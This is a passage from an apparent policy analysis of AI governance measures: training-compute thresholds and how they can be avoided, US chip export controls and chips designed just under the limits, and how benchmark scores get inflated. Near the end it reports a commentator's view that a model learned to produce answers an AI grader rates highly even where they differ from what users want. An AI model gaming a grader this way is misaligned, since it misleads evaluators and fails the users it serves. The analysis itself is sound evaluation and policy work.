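| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the slower rate, the capability requires more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute for about 25 months, so halving the estimate gives regulators only ten more months. The first developer to reach a new capability will probably still cross the threshold, because the algorithms will not yet have improved further. Regulators can study that developer's model, but developers who reach the same capability a year or two later may not have to notify them.

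Meanwhile, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations and two had used more than 10^26. To forecast later numbers, Kumar and Manning projected global AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. Most training compute goes to large models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 90% of it.

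Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (with a 90% chance of between 103 and 306) and 81 above 10^26 (between 45 and 148). The forecast depends on how fast AI compute grows. They combined two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, giving the lower one three times the weight, and acknowledged that this choice was subjective. The count is too low, especially for smaller models, because their data cover only notable ones. But it also includes some models that will never go on sale in the EU.

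Improving algorithms and growing training runs call for opposite changes to a compute threshold. A regulator who wants to catch a fixed level of danger has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, by sixfold a year on the estimate of Ho and colleagues, whereas one who wants to examine only the most advanced models has to raise it as training runs grow, which they had done by four- to fivefold a year over the previous decade. The EU's AI Act combines both aims by treating models as dangerous when they match the most advanced ones.

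### What a training total leaves out

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) described many of these problems before the EU's duties took effect. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over other numbers. She also showed that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. These comparisons mostly pair a newer small model with an older large one, so they are better evidence that the capability a given amount of compute produces drifts over time than that compute has stopped mattering.

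In 2025, Epoch AI and a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind jointly raised three issues. Some operations add more capability than others, the usual totals omit some of the compute that developers use, and a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training.

Some operations improve a model more than others, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built from it through further training. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest competition problems in MATH, the scores were 50% and 95%. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, though OpenAI has not published the amounts. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high think for longer before it answered. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero scored 10%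 on a mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

A plain total can therefore rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and 9 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, while another uses 1.2 × 10^25 for pretraining alone. The EU would presume that only the second model poses a systemic risk, although the first is probably better at difficult reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the turn to reinforcement learning, although the timing alone cannot prove that reinforcement learning caused it.

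Computation used to run a model doesn't count towards its training total. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem on each attempt, and a test can identify a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The extra attempts cost more to run but require no further training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation at the time of use could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it.

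Extra attempts help less when nobody can check the answers, and the gains eventually level off. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times its usual computation might be unable to use most of it. Regulators also could not simply add this computation to the total, because it depends on what each customer does after release. Tools raise the same difficulty. Epoch AI mentions Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at programming by giving them access to files and other software, without additional training.

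In distillation, a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs, so much of the compute behind it was used in a training run that the rules do not count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the worry that a developer could train a nearly equal student with less than 10^25 operations. It adds that this may not succeed, because the AI Act also lets officials classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. Developers already distil routinely for commercial reasons, since small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one.

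### Claude models below 10^26

Defenders of thresholds could answer most of these criticisms by pointing to the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, conceded that small models sometimes beat larger ones. But it argued that the most advanced models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would appear in them first.

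A disclosure in December 2026 weakened this argument. Jared Kaplan, whose work on scaling laws supplied the EU's formula for estimating compute, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He was discussing whether pretraining loss could serve as a limit on development. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong.

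Under California's definition, a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The EU's lower threshold still covers it if training used more than 10^25 operations, but Anthropic has not published totals for individual models. The disclosure also suggests that counts of models above a threshold may be too high, because they rely on outside estimates. If calculations of algorithmic efficiency used the same estimates, they may have understated the true gains, because the latest models needed less compute than researchers assumed.

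Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the largest may have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov thought that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, probably had. Nesov had earlier estimated, partly from the price that customers pay, that training a smaller model, Opus 4, took about 3 × 10^26 operations. To explain why this is higher than Kaplan's statement implies, Nesov now guesses that Anthropic's chips ran further below their peak speed than the estimate had assumed, that the company trained on fewer tokens per parameter, and that it used 16-bit numbers rather than 8-bit ones. Even careful outside estimates can evidently be wrong by a factor of three or more.

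These gaps matter most for proposals to stop large training runs altogether. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal for an international pause that would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than expected, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. With chips that perform 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips, while a run of 10^25 takes about 3,200, which a government or company could hide much more easily. Nesov was less pessimistic about the strongest models. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

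### Ways to move the threshold

Most critics want governments to adjust thresholds, and many defenders agree. Hooker proposed flagging a top percentile of the models released each year, and ranking models by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper for policymakers from her company, Cohere, also called for thresholds that change over time. Kumar and Manning examined a similar rule, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a number a small agency could plan for.

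Both rules keep the workload steady whether or not the models are dangerous. A top 5% contains five models out of a hundred even if twenty of them could help an attacker. A percentile also loses much of compute's appeal to regulators, because a developer cannot know before training which models its rivals will release that year. A threshold relative to the largest run is easier to predict, provided that the developer of that run reports its size honestly. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders could not work out the size themselves.

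Heim and Koessler, who made the main case for compute thresholds, consider effective compute a highly promising alternative. This measure multiplies the operations a developer used by its gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations with methods six times as efficient as in the base year has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26. The threshold could then stay the same as algorithms improve, but somebody has to measure the multiplier for each developer. Developers keep their best methods secret, and the usual way to estimate the gain is to compare benchmark scores, which compute thresholds were meant to let regulators avoid at this early stage.

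In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would block training runs above a compute limit, partly through controls built into chips. They acknowledge that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit outdated, so they propose an expert panel that lowers the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. For example, if one developer needed 10^26 operations to achieve certain test results and another later needed 2.5 × 10^25, the panel could cut the limit to a quarter of its previous level. They reject capability tests as the trigger because no test covers every danger, but they would use them to calibrate the limit, with a wide safety margin until the tests improve.

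### Anthropic's 10^25 and its critics

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential federal safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), under the draft the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft set its threshold for frontier models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law.

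David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected immediately. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". He thought the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He objected again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

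Part of this objection is sound. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run of 10^25 operations on 3,200 chips would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. If the required tests and paperwork cost $1 million per model, they would add 7% to the cost of that run but only 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. Cheaper chips will let more companies cross the threshold. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration on present forecasts. Even if each of the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect by 2028 came from a different California company, those companies would be a small fraction of the region's technology firms.

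Kaplan's disclosure, published four days after Sacks spoke, casts doubt on the factor of a hundred. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than ten times the proposed threshold, so a law that started at 10^26 would not cover them. If the purpose is to examine models that advance the frontier, the lower number is easier to defend now than when the draft leaked. Sacks could fairly reply that a threshold low enough to cover an efficient leader also covers less efficient companies whose models pose no comparable danger. A law could reduce the burden on those companies by letting them show that their models lag behind the frontier, as the EU does.

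Safety advocates attacked the draft from the other direction. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their complaint that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and quotes one who described the reaction as "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised a revision. Raising the threshold would have addressed Sacks's objection but not theirs.

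### Thresholds for companies instead of models

Sacks's phrase "true frontier companies" points to a different kind of rule, which applies to a developer because of its size and covers all its models. Epoch AI suggested regulating companies as one way to avoid arguments over which operations count. Under a threshold of 10^25 operations per model, a company could train four models of 8 × 10^24 operations each, 3.2 × 10^25 in total, and none would qualify. A rule for companies would cover all four, as well as a distilled model or one whose abilities come mainly from reinforcement learning, and officials would not have to decide how to count the compute for either of those.

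California and New York already base their heaviest duties partly on company size, but a company must also exceed a compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue would therefore escape these duties if all its models stayed below 10^26, a realistic possibility for an efficient developer given Kaplan's figures. If meeting either condition were enough, the laws would cover that company, along with a well-funded start-up that has a huge model and no sales. They would also cover large firms that train only modest models, so those firms would need an exemption.

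Other measures of size are easier to manipulate than revenue. A threshold based on AI research spending would cover start-ups that sell nothing yet, but Chinese firms reported office costs as research when tax relief depended on research spending. A developer near a spending threshold would have a reason to do the opposite and report research costs as something else. Any threshold based on company size also needs rules about ownership. California adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own so that a group cannot stay below the threshold by splitting itself up.

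### Avoidance, feared and observed

Hooker warned that a loosely specified count of operations would illustrate Goodhart's law. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could keep such data just under half of the total and face the general threshold instead. She cited models that had abilities in biology without being mainly biological, such as Meta's Galactica. Meta released Galactica in 2022, before the order, so it illustrates the gap but is not evidence that anyone exploited it. The lower threshold was also too strict in at least one case, since the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without any clear increase in danger.

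The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to stop training just short of it. Heim and Koessler thought this would make a developer's model less capable, and a large cut in compute certainly would, but a small cut would make little difference. Reducing a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to just under 10^25 cuts compute by a factor of 1.2, which sixfold annual gains in efficiency would make up for in about five weeks. Whether a developer would do this depends on how burdensome the duties are compared with the value of launching five weeks sooner.

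Developers can also split training compute across model versions or companies. Nesov believes that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining from earlier versions of a model. If a company used 6 × 10^24 operations on a first version and as many again on a second, the two together would exceed 10^25, though neither would alone. The EU's rules add them, but an outsider who sees two separate releases may not. Splitting the work between companies is harder to deal with. If one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an independent partner adds 3 × 10^25, the finished model passes California's threshold, but neither company has used enough compute to be covered by the law. Hooker noted that the total is even harder to trace when developers publish half-finished models for others to continue.

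There is no evidence so far that AI developers do any of this to escape regulation. Capable models below the thresholds exist, as do distilled models and models that several companies trained in turn, but efficiency and cost explain them well enough. Anthropic is also unlikely to have kept a model below 10^26 to avoid regulation, since it proposed a threshold ten times lower. But the lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because the American rules are recent, the EU has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and most developers keep their compute totals secret.

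Regulators could look for avoidance by checking whether unusually many models sit just below the threshold, as economists did with Chinese tax records. But the economists had precise ratios for a large number of firms, whereas only a few dozen models come anywhere near 10^25. The EU also accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a developer that stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 could report anything from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 in good faith. That error would spread a cluster across both sides of the threshold. To find one, officials would need the developers' own training logs, including those for models that developers did not have to report because they fell below the threshold.

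## Chip performance limits in export controls

The United States also limits the hardware that developers train on. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips above a stated performance to China, and officials normally refuse one. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's AI chips, has responded several times by designing a chip that falls just below the limit. Anyone can check this by comparing the official rules with the chips' sales documents.

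### How regulators rate a chip

AI models spend most of their computation on one step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of these steps a chip can do each second, weighted by the length of the numbers in bits:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length.

The 2 in the formula for total processing performance (TPP) counts the two operations in each step. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip until 2022, does 156 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Weighting by bit length therefore avoids the uncertainty that precision causes in counts of training compute.

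Performance density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Link speed is how much data a chip can exchange with other chips each second. It matters because developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips, which must keep passing partial results to one another. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its own memory, and the first American limits did not cover it.

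Nvidia's specifications give these values for its main chips and the versions it made for China:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

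### The A800 and H800

The first limits came from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. The rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 exceeded the first threshold by 4% and met the second exactly. Because a chip had to meet both thresholds to be covered, a manufacturer could keep selling by lowering either value.

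In November 2022, Nvidia told Reuters about the A800, a version of the A100 with its link speed reduced to 400 gigabytes a second. The company had begun making it in the third quarter, because a government letter in August had indicated roughly where the limits would be. In March 2023, Nvidia confirmed the H800, which had the same link speed as the A800 and more than three times the TPP at which a chip with fast links would have required a licence.

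Reducing the speed of the links between chips slows training by a smaller proportion. If chips with links of 900 gigabytes a second spend 10% of a training run waiting for data from one another, chips with links of 400 gigabytes a second would wait 2.25 times as long, and the whole run would take 12.5% longer. Better software can recover some of the lost time. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and reported in December 2024 that it had reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. V3 matched leading American models of that year on many benchmarks.

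The Bureau of Industry and Security had by then changed the rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that the bureau had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### The H20 and its relatives

The 2023 rule replaced the earlier score with TPP, because chipmakers had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". It also dropped the link test, although the bureau's reply to one commenter still stated that it had kept it. Chips for data centres now came under the rule at any link speed if they had

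- a TPP of 4,800 or more,
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The bureau added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one large one. Exporters of chips in the weaker part of this range could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for any objection instead of applying for a licence. The rule covered gaming chips only if their TPP was at least 4,800.

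About three weeks after the announcement, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had three new data-centre chips for China. A gaming chip followed in December. Each one fell just short of a different limit:

| Chip | Value | Limit | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP of 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.14 | 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP of 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |
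| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | TPP of 4,707 | 4,800 | 1.9% |

Four chips, each just under a different limit, are very unlikely to be a coincidence, though one could be. Chinese companies showed a similar pattern when those in each size group clustered at the research ratio required of that group.

The density limit made the H20 expensive for what it could do. To stay under the limit of 3.2 with a TPP of 2,368, its processor needed an area of at least 2,368 / 3.2 = 740 square millimetres. Nvidia made the processor as large as the H100's, at 814 square millimetres, but it had only 15% of the H100's TPP, so a developer would need almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100.

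With the link test gone, Nvidia restored the links to 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100. Bandwidth is valuable when a model answers users, because the chip has to read nearly all the model's parameters from memory for each token it writes. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, could therefore write at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, while an H20 could write 57. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Memory bandwidth also became more useful for training as developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which models write large amounts of text to learn from.

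In December 2024, officials restricted sales of separate high-speed memory chips to China, but not memory that came in the same package as a processor, as in Nvidia's H20. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. By July the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

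### Limits fitted to existing chips

The next rule allowed far more powerful chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by allowing case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so this time the government seems to have set the limits to fit the chip.

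The conditions make it harder to design a chip to fall just under the limit. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter must explain any change to its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, whereas the bureau had previously relied on the highest figure in the manufacturer's brochure. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China may not exceed half the total that American customers have received, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

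### Renting chips abroad

Limits on shipments to China do not stop Chinese companies from using chips elsewhere. The bureau wrote in 2023 that Chinese firms were using data centres abroad, and asked cloud companies for comments on possible rules. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had gained access to these chips at a data centre in Norway through a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary provided 73% of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, the British company that ran the data centre.

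In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to remote access to chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

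Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new limit as a combined TPP of 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that are linked. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the limit is about 333 B200s, and ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway would be about six times the limit. At 40% utilisation, chips at the limit would take between six and thirteen months, depending on the precision of the numbers, to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A customer who stays under the limit in one place therefore cannot quickly train a model that reaches that threshold.

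A Chinese company could still get around the limit on the total by renting a little less than that amount in each of several unlinked data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators to work out whether their sites count as linked and whether to separate Chinese customers' computing from that of others. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for social media users. The same chips can run these systems and train language models, so a company like ByteDance has a reason to mislabel some training as recommendation work. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, too recently for anyone to know whether this happens.

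The government took longer to close some gaps than others:

| What the rules left free | Who used the gap | Time until the government acted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on chips with slow links | Nvidia, with the A800 and H800 | 12 months |
| Memory bandwidth and link speed | Nvidia, with the H20 | 18 months |
| Use of chips outside China | Chinese customers of foreign data centres | 49 months |

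The months are counted from the rule that left each gap to the measure that addressed it. The last gap, chip rental, was also the hardest to see, because renting out a chip creates no new product literature. The law played a part too, because the bureau had long treated the rental of computing power as a service, not an export. The new rule gets around this by regulating the chips that go into the data centre.

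### Evasion or the intended result

Critics of Nvidia say it designed chips for China to evade the controls. They argue that the A800 had no purpose except to pass the link test, and it gave Chinese developers the full processing speed of the A100. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that it could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20, which Nvidia had already designed by then, did not require an export licence for another 16 months.

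On the other view, a limit also defines what companies may sell. The 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" fast links. This wording suggests that its drafters expected manufacturers to sell slower versions and wanted to prevent buyers from speeding them up again. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. In its 2023 reply to critics, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to restrict trade where security required it "while not impairing trade for civil applications". Nine days after her warning, Raimondo told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China".

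The H20 fits this second view better than the H800 does. Its arithmetic performance was far below the H100's, as the 2023 rule intended, and its main strength was a property the rule did not mention. The H800 kept nearly everything the bureau had wanted to withhold. In both cases Nvidia published the specifications and broke no rule. Raimondo's two statements also show that officials had not decided how much they wanted to block, and choosing a different number could not have resolved that.

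### What carries over to limits on models

Nvidia's chips show how closely a company can design to a limit when access to a large market depends on staying under it. Developers have less reason to keep a model below a training compute threshold, because crossing it usually brings tests and paperwork but doesn't stop them from selling the model. They would have more reason to stay below if the duties became much heavier or a law banned larger models outright.

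Avoiding a training-compute threshold would also be harder to detect than avoiding a chip limit. Chipmakers have to publish specifications to attract buyers, and laboratories can test chips after they leave the factory. Training runs are private, and officials cannot tell from a finished model how many operations its training used. The government took a year to respond to the A800 even though the chip's link speed was public, and it could take longer when only the developer knows the relevant figure. A developer can also resume training a model that was below the threshold when officials last checked, whereas a chip's maximum speed is fixed once it is made.

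The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also put an export control on model weights, or parameters. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers keep the weights private. The government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody has seen how developers would respond.

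## How benchmark scores are produced, reported and inflated

Governments and companies use benchmark scores, along with chip speed and training compute, to judge AI models. To produce a score, someone has to write the tasks, set up the software around the model, decide how many attempts it gets, grade the answers and choose which results to publish. Each of these choices can change the score even if the model stays the same.

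### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that the non-profit foundation ARC Prize released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

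The setup, or harness, is the software that passes tasks to a model and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard setup held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and short notes. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

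ARC Prize replied that using one setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. In September 2026 it decided to publish both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the model that came before GPT-6.2 Astra, at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
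|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher with the adapted setup and no reasoning effort than with the standard setup and maximum effort. The adapted runs also cost less.

The percentages compare the number of moves a model needs on each level with the median for people who completed that level, so they are not the share of games that a model solved. The median excludes people who gave up, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48%.

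Which setup is better depends on the purpose of the test. A regulator worried about misuse should look at the best setup available, because an attacker would use it. Ranking developers requires a common setup, and on the standard one Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Subtracting a fixed amount won't convert one kind of score into the other, because the gap varies by model. It is 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% on the best setup and 49.8% on the standard one.

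TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapted setup with Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

### Who writes the questions and who has seen them

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI gathered from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier leading models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the announcement. Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open, and said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The version of o3 that went on sale in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested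 it. OpenAI had used more computation in its test, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath.

Developers train models on much of the public internet, so training data can contain test questions even if nobody intends it. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems that closely resembled those in a popular benchmark, GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The most advanced models showed little difference. Leaked test questions can therefore distort rankings as well as raise scores.

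SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to leakage because it asks models to fix bugs in public software projects whose fixes are already online. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark. Every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. OpenAI also audited tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Leakage raised scores and faulty checks lowered them, but the net effect was unknown.

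*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize accepts record scores only on hidden tasks, to limit leakage. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% on hidden ones with the same setup, although the public games may be easier. Hidden tasks can still leak, because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test its model, which is why it calls this set "semi-private". It keeps a fully private set for contest entries that run offline.

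Even a benchmark that never leaks stops being useful once the best models solve nearly everything in it. The winning score in ARC Prize's contest on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the process with a simple model. The power of a question to tell leading models apart is

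φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure).

Here φ is largest when the question's difficulty matches the capability of the leading models, and it falls as the question gets easier or harder. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers or their models have already seen the question or prepared for it. A question of exactly the right difficulty with an exposure of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its original power.

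Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and every leading model can answer the same 80. If one model also solves 15 of the other 20 and another solves 10, their scores are 95% and 90%, a gap of five points. On the 20 questions that still distinguish the models, they score 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points. With so few questions, luck could account for much of that larger gap.

### Attempts and graders

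Developers can also raise a score by letting the model try again. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a setup in which a model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them against what happens. They disclose that they reran every game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the higher result. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 50 or 100 on any game, so it averages 75 on one attempt. If the same model replays the games it scored 50 on and keeps the better result, its average rises to 87.5. Most of the reported improvement probably came from the setup, since the model Sol scored 95% with it and 13% with the standard one on the same games.

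Developers can also make repeated attempts on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few developers could test many private versions there and publish only the best. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. An increase of that size is plausible. If the versions' measured scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 27 points, the best of 20 will be about 50 points above the average, and the best of three about 23. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of votes against the lower-scoring one.

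The organization that runs the leaderboard answered that any developer could submit several versions, and that learning which one users prefer is a legitimate reason to test. This is a fair point if the versions differ in quality, but if their scores differ mostly by luck, the winner's score will overstate how good it is, a case of regressional failure. The solution would be to discard the votes that picked the winner and score it on new ones.

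The version of a model that a developer tests may also differ from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. Meta denied inflating its results, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

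Grading is easy when a problem has one correct numerical answer. For essays, medical advice or office work, benchmark makers often use another AI model as the grader, and changing the grader can change the score. A model can also learn to produce answers that an AI grader will rate highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thought that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at this, and that such answers might differ from what the user wanted.

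### Scores that changed after publication

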